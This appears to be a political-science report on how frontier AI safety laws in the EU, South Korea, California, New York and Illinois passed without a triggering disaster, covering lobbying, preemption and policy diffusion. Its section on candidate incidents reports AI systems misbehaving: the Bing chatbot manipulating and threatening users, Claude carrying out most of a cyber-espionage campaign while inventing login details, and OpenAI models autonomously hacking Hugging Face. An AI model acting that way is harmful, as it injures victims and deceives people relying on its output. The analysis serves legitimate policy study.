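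An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Cooley advised companies in March 2026 that both laws would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted. DWT expected the federal government to argue that New York's disclosure rules compel speech or burden interstate commerce. The commerce argument may be harder to make against New York than against California, because the RAISE Act expressly covers only models with a link to the state.

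### Illinois keeps the audits

Illinois acted much faster. Its sponsors announced the contents of SB 315 on 13 May 2026, in a package of eight AI bills, and both houses had passed it two weeks later. Schweikert reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026) that legislators modelled it on the California and New York laws to further a national standard missing at the federal level.

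Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, compared AI to the "wild, wild West" and said that lawmakers could not repeat their hands-off approach to social media. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, spoke of "the most catastrophic risks" to public safety. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, told legislators that three leading companies had found that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) also mentions Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had made news the month before.

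The audits drew most of the opposition. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of start-ups called the American Innovators Network, called them an expensive requirement for companies with few or no lawyers. That objection is weak, since the audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. His better point was that, as the industry grows, a fixed revenue threshold will cover more companies than legislators had in mind. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained that nothing in the draft would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

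Legislators responded by rewriting the audit section instead of deleting it. They specified who could perform an audit, what it should cover and how auditors must protect confidential information, as requested by Senate Republicans, Anthropic, Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. They also delayed the audit requirement until 2028. TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Didech answered that a working group of legislators had looked into the market and found enough specialist firms and large accounting companies to do the work.

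The delay cannot be the whole reason the audits survived, because California's July 2025 draft would have given auditors until 2030 and still lost its audit requirement. Support from developers probably mattered more. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed SB 315, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) says it helped that "a key voice in the debate had a sudden change of heart", apparently meaning OpenAI, which had not campaigned for SB 53. Governor JB Pritzker also showed no sign of vetoing the bill, and wrote on the evening of the House vote that he looked forward to signing it.

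When Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, he said that AI came with "catastrophic risk, much of which isn't fully understood yet", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). In Dougherty's report, he also said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests".

### Did the federal threat slow the states or spur them?

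California's and New York's sponsors had introduced the first two bills by March 2025, before the Senate took up the moratorium, so the threat of federal preemption did not prompt them. It did not stop them either. New York's legislature passed its bill while the moratorium was still pending, and Hochul signed it just over a week after the executive order. The legislature finished passing the amended version on 11 March 2026, which was also the Commerce Department's 90-day deadline for listing state laws it considered onerous.

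California's timing could support either view. Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 eight days after the Senate removed the moratorium. He may have been waiting for that vote, in which case the threat delayed him slightly. But he also needed time to turn the June report of the governor's expert group into a bill.

Utah is the best evidence that federal pressure could hold a state back. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop his AI transparency bill. Fiefia publicly defied the administration and won his race for the state Senate in June, but Utah was not one of the three states with a frontier AI law that summer. All three had Democratic governors, who had little to lose by defying Trump and perhaps something to gain. The White House has more influence over legislators in its own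 party, so federal pressure may have mattered most in states where no law passed. Those cases are also the hardest to count because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record.

Some politicians cited Washington as a reason to act. On the day she signed the RAISE Act, Hochul wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Illinois legislators said they were going ahead because the federal government had not acted. Most of these complaints were about Washington's inaction on AI rather than its efforts to stop the states, so the inaction probably spurred the states more than those efforts did.

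The federal threat may also have influenced what the laws contain. Washington's main complaint was about 50 conflicting sets of rules, which is harder to make against states with nearly identical laws. Avoiding that complaint would have been a sensible reason for Hochul to choose California's text, but nothing in her approval message shows that it was her reason.

### Lobbying and campaign money

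Gounardes and Bores said that technology companies and venture capitalists spent "millions" trying to kill or weaken the RAISE Act. They did not break the figure down, and they had an interest in making their opponents look powerful. Campaign spending is easier to trace. In August 2025, two months after the bill passed, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The group wants Congress, not the states, to regulate AI.

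Another network, Public First, formed to counter it. Brad Carson, the former congressman who runs Public First, told the Associated Press that the network had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave it $20 million (Newsday, 2026).

The two sides opposed each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, where Bores was a candidate. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and that groups favouring AI regulation spent $19 million for him. Leading the Future had by then accepted the amended RAISE Act, which Bores wrote. The $8 million was eight times the Act's maximum penalty for a first violation. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the groups were partly sending a signal to other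 politicians about what happens to those who regulate AI with or without the industry's input.

Leading the Future's spending did not defeat Bores's policy, because Micah Lasher, who beat him, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same agenda. It is also hard to say that the spending defeated Bores. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from a group backed by Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, and an ally of Bores told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him.

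The attacks on Bores do not seem to have deterred Illinois legislators either. The House there passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 at the height of the Manhattan campaign. Legislators had some protection because OpenAI supported their bill, even while its president was helping to fund the attacks.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the year's primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores's race, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of federal records. By late October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million. The Intercept's analysis, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), attributes a change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election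 bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). All three states had enacted their laws before the November results, so the results can at most influence what other states do next.

### Copying or independent concern?

Three states passed similar laws within ten months. They might have reached the same conclusion separately, from the same evidence about AI, or the first law might have made the others more likely, which political scientists call policy diffusion.

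California gave other states the text of an enacted law that large developers had said they could accept. A legislature with few AI specialists can adopt such a text in weeks, as Illinois did. Companies have a reason to support the copies, because complying with a second law that uses the same definitions adds little cost. OpenAI calls its version of this strategy "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws become the national standard that Congress has not passed. According to Schweikert, industry lobbyists had urged Illinois legislators to pursue such a standard.

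Governors and sponsors also like to be ahead of other states. Hochul said that New York was "setting the national standard", and Gounardes claimed it had the strongest law in the country. A state that only copies cannot claim to lead, so each state took the existing text and added to it. New York added a faster deadline and a new office, and Illinois added the audits. Kudon complained that the audits broke an understanding that all three states would follow one framework.

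Shared wording is strong evidence of copying, especially where the choice is arbitrary. Two states independently worried about catastrophe might both regulate frontier models, but they would not both choose thresholds of 50 casualties and $500 million in revenue. New York's legislature had chosen 100 casualties and a test based on computing costs, then changed both to match California. *The new frontier* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", the spread of California's rules to other states.

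But wording shows only where a state got its text. The order of votes is better evidence of why it wanted a law. New York's legislature voted before California had enacted anything, so SB 53 cannot explain its decision, although the earlier debate over SB 1047 may have helped. New York's bill therefore arose from concern about risk, though most of its final content came from diffusion.

Illinois is harder to explain because both copying and concern were present at once. Copying would lead legislators to act soon after a comparable state and cite its law in debate, and concern would lead them to act soon after new evidence of danger and cite that evidence. SB 315 moved about six weeks after New York's final amendment and a month after the news of Mythos, and its supporters cited both. But legislators in every other state had also heard about Mythos, and nearly all of them adjourned without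 passing a frontier AI law. Evidence of danger was apparently not enough without sponsors, a usable text and a willing governor.

Private records could help to separate diffusion from concern about risk, particularly drafts and correspondence that show when the Illinois sponsors decided to act and who approached them. If the next states to pass such laws are mostly Democratic and copy the existing text, diffusion is the likelier cause. Concern about risk would be more plausible if Democratic and Republican states acted after new test results and wrote different rules. Departures from the template would also help to separate the causes, because a state that adds a costly duty against industry's wishes is doing more than copying.

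Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, asked whether laws based on this template would lead to stronger rules or allow "relatively modest baseline accountability standards" to become the long-term norm. A New York bill on third-party verification of AI developers' compliance may provide an early answer. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) records that it reached a state Senate committee on 15 May 2026, two days after the Illinois announcement. The bill would restore something close to the audits that Bores originally proposed.

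## Was there really no triggering incident?

Between late 2022 and the Illinois signing in July 2026, at least eight events could be called the trigger for one of the five laws, and some of them did damage. An event counts as a trigger here only if it came before the decisive vote and the law's supporters relied on it.

### Three scares in Europe

ChatGPT's release is the usual candidate for a triggering incident in the EU. It came a year before the political agreement on the AI Act, and Parliament wrote its rules for foundation models in response. But it was a product launch, and nobody died, lost money or lost the use of a computer system because of it. It fits one of Kingdon's categories of focusing event, a symbol that catches on. Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon defined focusing events too broadly, and ChatGPT illustrates the problem, because if a popular product is enough, nearly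 every law on a new technology has a triggering event.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot came closer to the fears behind the Act's upper tier. In February 2023, a week after its launch, it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It threatened other users. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, whose training compute was probably above the EU's eventual threshold, and Microsoft had evidently not foreseen how it would behave. Within days, the company limited conversations to five turns. The episode was alarming, but it did no harm of the kind the Act's upper tier addresses.

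At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The authority objected that ChatGPT had no age check and that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data. It also cited a leak that had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. People did suffer a small harm, a breach of privacy that the authority could already act on under EU law.

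All three episodes came before Parliament's vote in June 2023. In April a dozen MEPs working on the Act, including Brando Benifei, published an open letter promising rules for very powerful AI. They based the promise on the speed of recent progress and on the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in training. When the Spanish presidency proposed the upper tier that October, it cited no case of a model causing the harms it feared.

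### Developers' own test results

By 2025 the leading developers were publishing worrying findings about their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards in May, and in July OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as having "high" biological capability. Both companies called these steps precautions, because neither had established that its model crossed the relevant threshold.

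Sponsors relied heavily on findings like these. On the day the New York Senate passed the RAISE Act, Gounardes cited OpenAI's statement that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat. That July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and that the world was not taking the company's warnings seriously. Gounardes and Alex Bores said in a joint statement that Altman was making the case for their bill (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*). The testimony that Schweikert reported before the Illinois Senate vote was also about companies' own evaluations.

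Gounardes's June statement mentioned real misuse: surveillance in China, scams run from Cambodia, and a "global cybercrime network". The last phrase matches the title of a Microsoft post from that February about a group that sold illicit access to AI services, which people used to make sexual images of celebrities. People had caused these harms by using AI as a tool, whereas the RAISE Act was about biological weapons and crimes that a model commits largely on its own. Gounardes gave the misuse one sentence, and the rest of his case relied on forecasts and tests.

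Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained their reliance on such evidence by quoting the International AI Safety Report. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures based on limited evidence may prove useless, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. The staff probably would not have needed this argument if they had had a suitable incident to cite.

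A run of test results is an indicator in Kingdon's sense, and it is less sudden than a disaster. But DeLeo and colleagues see no clear line between indicators and focusing events, because indicators that build up quickly can put a problem on the agenda much as a disaster does. Their examples are the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Both killed thousands of people within months, while the AI results accumulated without anyone being hurt.

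### Attacks that used AI

The case against the premise is stronger for cyberattacks, where there were victims. On 27 August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal then tried to extort them, sometimes for more than $500,000. The report came just over two weeks before California's legislature voted on SB 53.

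California legislators do not seem to have acted on the extortion campaign. In the committee's September analysis, staff cited the International AI Safety Report in their discussion of cyberattacks and did not describe the campaign. More tellingly, nine days after Anthropic's disclosure, legislators amended the bill so that "catastrophic risk" no longer included cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help. If the campaign had triggered the law, they would surely have kept such attacks in the definition.

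On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported a more serious campaign, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per target. Claude's output also overstated its findings and sometimes included made-up login details, so the attackers had to check it. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to confirm its account.

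This is the best candidate among the eight, judged by how the harm happened. The state laws cover a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight", and a long operation with only a handful of human decisions comes close to that. But the report appeared six weeks after Newsom signed SB 53 and five months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, so it could have influenced only Governor Hochul's signature, New York's March 2026 amendment, and Illinois.

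There is little sign that the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed influenced New York's law. In August, Gounardes and Bores had defended their bill by citing the EU's code of practice and experts' warnings (Gounardes 2025, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*). When Hochul signed it in December, five weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, the New York State Senate release again relied on expert reports and mentioned no attack. The amended law also required developers to report fewer kinds of incident than the June bill had, whereas a state reacting to the campaign would probably have required them to report more.

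At the Illinois signing, Dougherty reported, Representative Daniel Didech mentioned a third attack, saying that people had already used AI systems "to attack a municipal water and drainage utility". He did not name the utility, but his description fits the one that serves Monterrey, Mexico, whose name includes the Spanish words for water and drainage. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government bodies and that the Monterrey utility was among the victims. If Didech meant this attack, legislators could have known about it, since it came about three months before the Illinois votes. But a person directed it, which makes it a weaker match for the statute than the espionage campaign. In Schweikert's reports on the two floor votes, supporters talked about biological weapons, social media and the lack of federal rules, and no one mentioned a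 utility.

### The jump in hacking ability

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the public. The announcement is a different kind of candidate for a triggering incident, because it was sudden and widely reported but involved no victims. The Illinois Senate voted about six weeks later.

Didech alluded to Mythos at the signing, and Schweikert used it to illustrate the danger when reporting the Senate vote. Their remarks are decent evidence that people in Springfield were thinking about the model, though not that it won any votes. Its effect is easier to see in Washington. According to a news story reposted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, members of Congress were "already on edge" about frontier models' hacking ability before news of the July incident. Lieu said that the Commerce Department had used export-control powers to restrict access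 to two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Federal officials were therefore prepared to act on a demonstrated capability without waiting for an attack.

### Scoring the candidates

The table scores each candidate event on the five criteria in Birkland's definition. The labels "sudden" and "learned together" refer to when the public heard of an attack, because the attacks themselves lasted for weeks. The last column separately shows whether the law's supporters are on record as using the event before a decisive vote.

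| Candidate | Sudden | Rare | Harm done or danger revealed | Definable place or group | Public and officials learned together | Used before a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Yes | Yes | Neither, clearly | No | Yes | Yes, in the EU |
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Danger revealed | No | Yes | No sign of it |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban, March 2023 | Yes | Yes | Minor harm | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
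| Developers' test results, 2025 | No | No | Danger revealed | No | Mostly | Yes, in all three states |
| Extortion campaign, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Harm | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Harm | Yes | Mostly | No sign of it |
| Mexican hacks, February 2026 | Yes | Less so | Harm | Yes | Mostly | Only at the signing, if at all |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Danger revealed | No | Yes | Possibly, in Illinois |

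Sponsors hardly mentioned the extortion and espionage campaigns, which meet almost every criterion for a focusing event. Yet sponsors in three states cited test results, which fail most of the criteria. One reason may be that the attacks were small compared with the harms the bills address. A legislator who wants to prevent an engineered epidemic can make a stronger case with a test of a model's biological knowledge than with a story about stolen data.

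DeLeo and colleagues offer another possible explanation. They cite research finding that single events seldom open a policy window, and windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates. On that view, the attacks may have added to a general sense that AI was becoming dangerous even though nobody named them, and public statements cannot rule this out.

### Borrowed harms

If a chatbot's part in a suicide counts, AI had already caused deaths by the time the American laws passed. A man in Belgium died in 2023 after weeks of conversation with a companion chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024, and his mother sued Character.AI that October. On 26 August 2025, less than three weeks before the votes on SB 53, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death.

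These are not the kind of harms the frontier laws regulate, because the deaths happened one at a time and did not require powerful models. The Belgian chatbot reportedly ran on a version of GPT-J, an open model trained with far less than a hundredth of the computing power set as the EU's threshold. But a harm can help pass a law that does not address it, because supporters can cite the harm or rely on the general anxiety it has caused.

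In California, the deaths mostly led to a separate law, SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. The legislature passed it in the same week as SB 53, the frontier law, and Newsom signed it two weeks after SB 53. New York had adopted safeguards for companion chatbots in its 2025 budget. Legislators worried about children therefore had a more suitable bill to vote for.

Illinois came closer to combining the two subjects in a wider bill, sponsored by Didech, that covered both frontier duties and child protection. According to Capitol News Illinois, it would have required large AI companies to report safety incidents involving children and to keep a protection plan for chatbots that minors were likely to use. Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version, then switched to the narrower SB 315, which the main interested parties had negotiated. If the sponsors had thought they needed children's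 safety to pass the frontier rules, they would have had a strong reason to keep the two together. Anthropic also supported the wider bill, so the split was not simply a concession to that company.

Legislators still dealt with catastrophic risk and existing AI harms together. SB 315 was one of eight AI bills in a package that Senator Laura Ellman described as aimed at "specific, ongoing issues", Capitol News Illinois reported. Another bill that senators sent to the House would have required developers to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer them to crisis services. When Edly-Allen listed the dangers behind the frontier bill for Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, she included biological threats, fraud and election interference. The last two were already happening, so she was borrowing support for the bill from current harms, though the Act's definition of catastrophic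 risk covers little of either.

Deepfakes followed much the same pattern as chatbot deaths. They led to labelling rules in South Korea and a new ban in the EU's omnibus. In New York, Hochul signed two bills in December 2025 on deceptive AI in advertising and the use of dead people's likenesses. Berman and Oberfield mention these bills before discussing what they call the "fundamental worries" behind the RAISE Act.

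Didech's other example at the signing was the "first AI-inspired mass shooting". He may have meant the killings at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, after which OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous year without alerting the police. When someone talks to a chatbot and then shoots people, the model has not helped with a weapon of mass destruction, acted alone or escaped control, so the shooting falls outside the Act's definition regardless of how many people died.

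Regret over social media, which did not involve harm from AI, was probably the most effective borrowed argument in Illinois. At the signing, Edly-Allen said that lawmakers had failed on social media and could not afford a bigger failure on AI. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reports that both parties seemed to agree that Washington had acted far too late on social media. That helps explain the lopsided votes. Legislators concluded that they should act sooner, which is an argument for anticipatory law, so it would be strange to count their regret as evidence that they had waited for harm.

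Borrowed harms did create demand for regulation that helped the frontier bills. The effect was clearest in the US Senate, where worries about children, robocalls and deepfakes helped to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. In state legislatures the effect was more diffuse. Voters' unease about AI made it safer to vote for any AI bill, but nobody can say how many votes SB 315 would have lost without it. The bill had plenty of votes to spare, with none against it in the state House and five against it in the state Senate.

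### An incident that nobody knew about

Some of the conduct behind the Hugging Face incident began before Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the last of the five, on 6 July 2026. But the public did not learn of the hack, which OpenAI models carried out autonomously, until after the signing.

An event can change a legislator's mind only if the legislator, or someone who influences them, knows about it. Birkland's definition therefore depends on when people learn of an event, and it requires the public and policymakers to learn of it at about the same time. DeLeo and colleagues connect this with what the economist Anthony Downs called "alarmed discovery", a sudden shared realisation that a problem exists. If a company or an agency learns first, it can fix the problem quietly or prepare its own account, and much of the pressure to legislate may never build up. Birkland adds that events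 give advocates material for more persuasive arguments, but advocates cannot use an event they have not heard of.

A secret incident could still influence a law through insiders. A developer that had seen its own models misbehave might drop its opposition to regulation without saying why. That isn't needed to explain OpenAI's support for SB 315, because the company had a public reason. Dougherty reports that in April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the state, with California and New York, could help create a "de facto" national direction. The legislature had also finished work on the bill by the end of May.

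A similar overlap in California has attracted less notice. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025 and detected the espionage campaign in the middle of that month, around the time of the final votes on the bill and about two weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic notified the authorities while it investigated, so a few officials knew about the campaign before the public did. In both states, "before any incident" can only mean that the legislators and governor are not known to have heard of one when they acted.

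### The verdict for each law

ChatGPT showed EU legislators what general-purpose models could do and led them to regulate the models themselves. The upper tier of rules was less closely tied to any event, because negotiators justified it by the unknown abilities of future models. None of the scares of 2023 caused the kind of harm this tier addresses.

In South Korea, the sexual deepfake scandal of 2024 strengthened the case for labelling AI-generated content. The duties for systems trained with the most compute had no comparable event behind them and drew on commitments developers made at the Seoul summit.

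California legislators relied on demonstrations of capability, such as laboratory tests and developers' risk ratings. The extortion campaign is a serious objection to the claim that no incident triggered the law, because it had victims and came before the vote. But legislators then narrowed the bill in a way that excluded such attacks.

**New York's sponsors also relied on capability demonstrations.** They briefly mentioned scams and surveillance, but those harms were borrowed from other AI issues, and the sponsors' case would have stood without them. The espionage campaign came too late to explain the June 2025 vote and apparently did not strengthen the final text.

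**Illinois: a capability demonstration with borrowed harms.** This is the least certain of the five verdicts. By May 2026, legislators could have known about Mythos and about three hacking campaigns that used frontier models. Didech's remarks at the signing show that at least one sponsor had come to see the danger as real. But in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats on the day of the Senate vote, Edly-Allen described the bill as putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". This verdict could change if committee transcripts or sponsors' correspondence showed that the utility attack or the espionage campaign had won over legislators before they voted.

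## What took the place of a disaster?

A disaster helps people who want a law in four ways. It draws attention to the problem, proves that the danger is real, makes delay look harmful, and protects politicians from the charge of overreacting. The *Exxon Valdez* spill did all four at once. Supporters of the frontier AI laws had to get this help from separate sources, most of which were also available where legislation failed.

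### Warnings and expert reports

Open letters mainly brought attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. That May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Several hundred experts signed it, including the heads of major AI companies.

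Members of the European Parliament responded to the pause letter within weeks. More than two years later, staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the extinction statement in their analysis of SB 53. The week after the bill passed, Senator Scott Wiener's office issued a press release, *What They Are Saying*, that quoted the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

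A letter is weak proof because a signature shows that an expert is worried, but not whether the worry is justified. The letters can help explain why frontier rules began to appear in 2023 and not earlier. But they were public everywhere, so they can't explain why California has a law and Michigan does not.

Official expert reports offer better proof, and they also give political cover, since a governor can say that the state's own panel recommended acting. Newsom's working group did this for SB 53. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 US states had set up AI committees and that 18 of these had published reports. The reports covered AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and their discussion of risks was often cursory. An expert committee therefore does not reliably lead to a frontier law, and it may not even discuss catastrophe.

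Britain is harder to explain this way. It has no frontier AI law, even though its government published the International AI Safety Report, which sponsors in New York and staff in California relied on, and runs a well-known institute that tests frontier models.

### Promises that legislators could copy

In July 2023 seven leading companies voluntarily promised at the White House to test models before release, with outside help, to protect model weights, and to share information about risks. Developers went further in the Seoul commitments of May 2024, agreeing to publish safety frameworks and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

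These promises made the bills easier for politicians to defend, because a sponsor could say that a bill asked companies only to keep their word, as Senator Scott Wiener's office did for SB 53. They also showed that compliance was feasible. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers that found close agreement between the companies' frameworks and the EU's code of practice.

Legislators in the American states wrote the promises about disclosure into law but left out the promise to hold back a dangerous model. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, it acted consistently with the Seoul pledge, but CSIS points out that no authority could have forced it to do so.

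Voluntary promises can also make a law seem unnecessary. After the news of Mythos, the White House considered a government review, but the executive order of June 2026 made it only a voluntary scheme. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In Britain, lawyers had widely expected legislation to make developers' voluntary safety testing compulsory, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*. Ministers had the same kind of template for a law as Wiener, but they did not use it.

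### Advocates, sponsors and voters

The attention a disaster brings fades, so someone has to keep pushing for a proposal. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, and Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. More than 50 organisations and companies registered their support, including the University of California, as well as trade unions and parents' groups, so a bill about catastrophes also had the backing of groups worried about jobs or children.

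Some of the same people worked on several of the laws. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the code's groups and was a lead writer of the California report. CSIS argues that the frameworks came to resemble each other because the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on all of them between late 2023 and 2025, not because other governments imported the EU's rules.

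This network probably created much of the urgency in the American states. But Wiener and Bengio had also backed SB 1047. Wiener persisted and tried again, and the bill was the main thing that changed between his two attempts.

Public opinion gave legislators political cover more than it pressured them to act. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 48% described themselves as worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% as optimistic or excited. Much of the worry was about jobs, national security and social stability. Migineishvili and colleagues report that surveys in the United States and elsewhere consistently find more concern than optimism. These findings don't show public demand for safety frameworks, and public support doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge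 Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* describes as "wildly popular" with the public.

### Bills in progress and text to imitate

When a bill is already before a legislature, its deadlines create urgency, as happened with the AI Act in the EU. In South Korea, the duties on frontier AI passed as a small part of a wider law.

Copying an enacted law mostly helps legislators defend their bills, since they can point out that companies already operate under that law. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" after SB 53, in which the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards California's text. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which has the same core duties for frontier developers as California's law and a three-year bar on state laws about AI development.

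### Where legislation failed or stalled

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, one of three acts in a larger bill on privacy and data. It covered "high-impact" AI systems, so it was closer to the EU's original proposal than to a frontier law. A House of Commons committee took it up in April 2023 and heard 137 witnesses, but never finished its study. The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. *Digital Policy Issues Face Uncertain Future After Prorogation of Parliament* (2025), by the law firm Blakes, explains that prorogation ends a session and all its pending bills.

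The prorogation killed a bill that already had few defenders. Attard-Frost (2025) writes in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* that officials drafted it largely behind closed doors with selected industry representatives. Trade unions, artists' organisations, human rights groups and the Assembly of First Nations objected, mostly because they thought it protected people too little. The government proposed amendments in November 2023 but did not win over the critics. In California, by contrast, unions and rights groups backed SB 53 even after legislators had weakened it.

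Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, note how much of the Canadian bill was tied to economic development. That cannot explain its failure, because South Korean legislators justified their law in much the same way. Political turmoil cannot explain it either. South Korea was in a worse crisis when its Assembly passed its law, 11 days before the Canadian bill died, but both main parties there accepted the text.

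When Canada's government returned to AI in June 2026, it shifted its focus to harms that had already happened rather than catastrophe. Its Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to reduce harmful content and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026).

Britain's new Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*), but it never introduced the bill. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) found AI legislation "conspicuously absent" from the government's programme in May 2026. That November, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed what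 the country still lacked, including legal powers to access models, require incident reports and stop a dangerous model.

By October, ministers had proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill already in Parliament that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would make independent testing compulsory. He said Britain could lose access to models developed abroad if it regulated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Both steps came after the Hugging Face incident, so they offer little evidence about what can take the place of an incident.

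Reynolds's worry points to bargaining power as a factor. Many frontier developers have their headquarters in California, and few would give up the EU's market. Britain has less leverage over them. South Korea doesn't have much either, but its largest fine is about $20,000, which gives developers little reason to leave.

Two American bills were still pending at the end of June 2026. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It would cover developers based on how much they spend on computing, with no threshold for the number of operations. Massachusetts's S. 2630 would use California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and make outside evaluation optional.

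The table compares the attempts. "Yes" means that the factor was present, not that it had any effect.

| Factor | Main job | Enacted laws | SB 1047 | Canada | UK | Michigan | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert warnings | Attention | All five | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official report on catastrophic risk | Proof, cover | Three states | Interim only | Interim only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
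| Voluntary commitments | Cover | All five | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organised supporters | Urgency | EU and three states | Yes | Few | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Public unease | Cover | At least three states | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Bill already moving | Urgency | EU, South Korea; partly California | No | Yes | Only from October 2026 | No | No |
| Enacted frontier law to copy | Cover | New York (final text), Illinois | No | No | Yes | Not followed so far | Yes |
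| Duties that leading developers could accept | Less opposition | Three states, probably South Korea; EU partly | No | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Probably |

Expert warnings, voluntary commitments and public unease were present almost everywhere, so they explain little about which attempts succeeded. Without them there might have been no frontier bills at all, but comparing places that all had them cannot test this.

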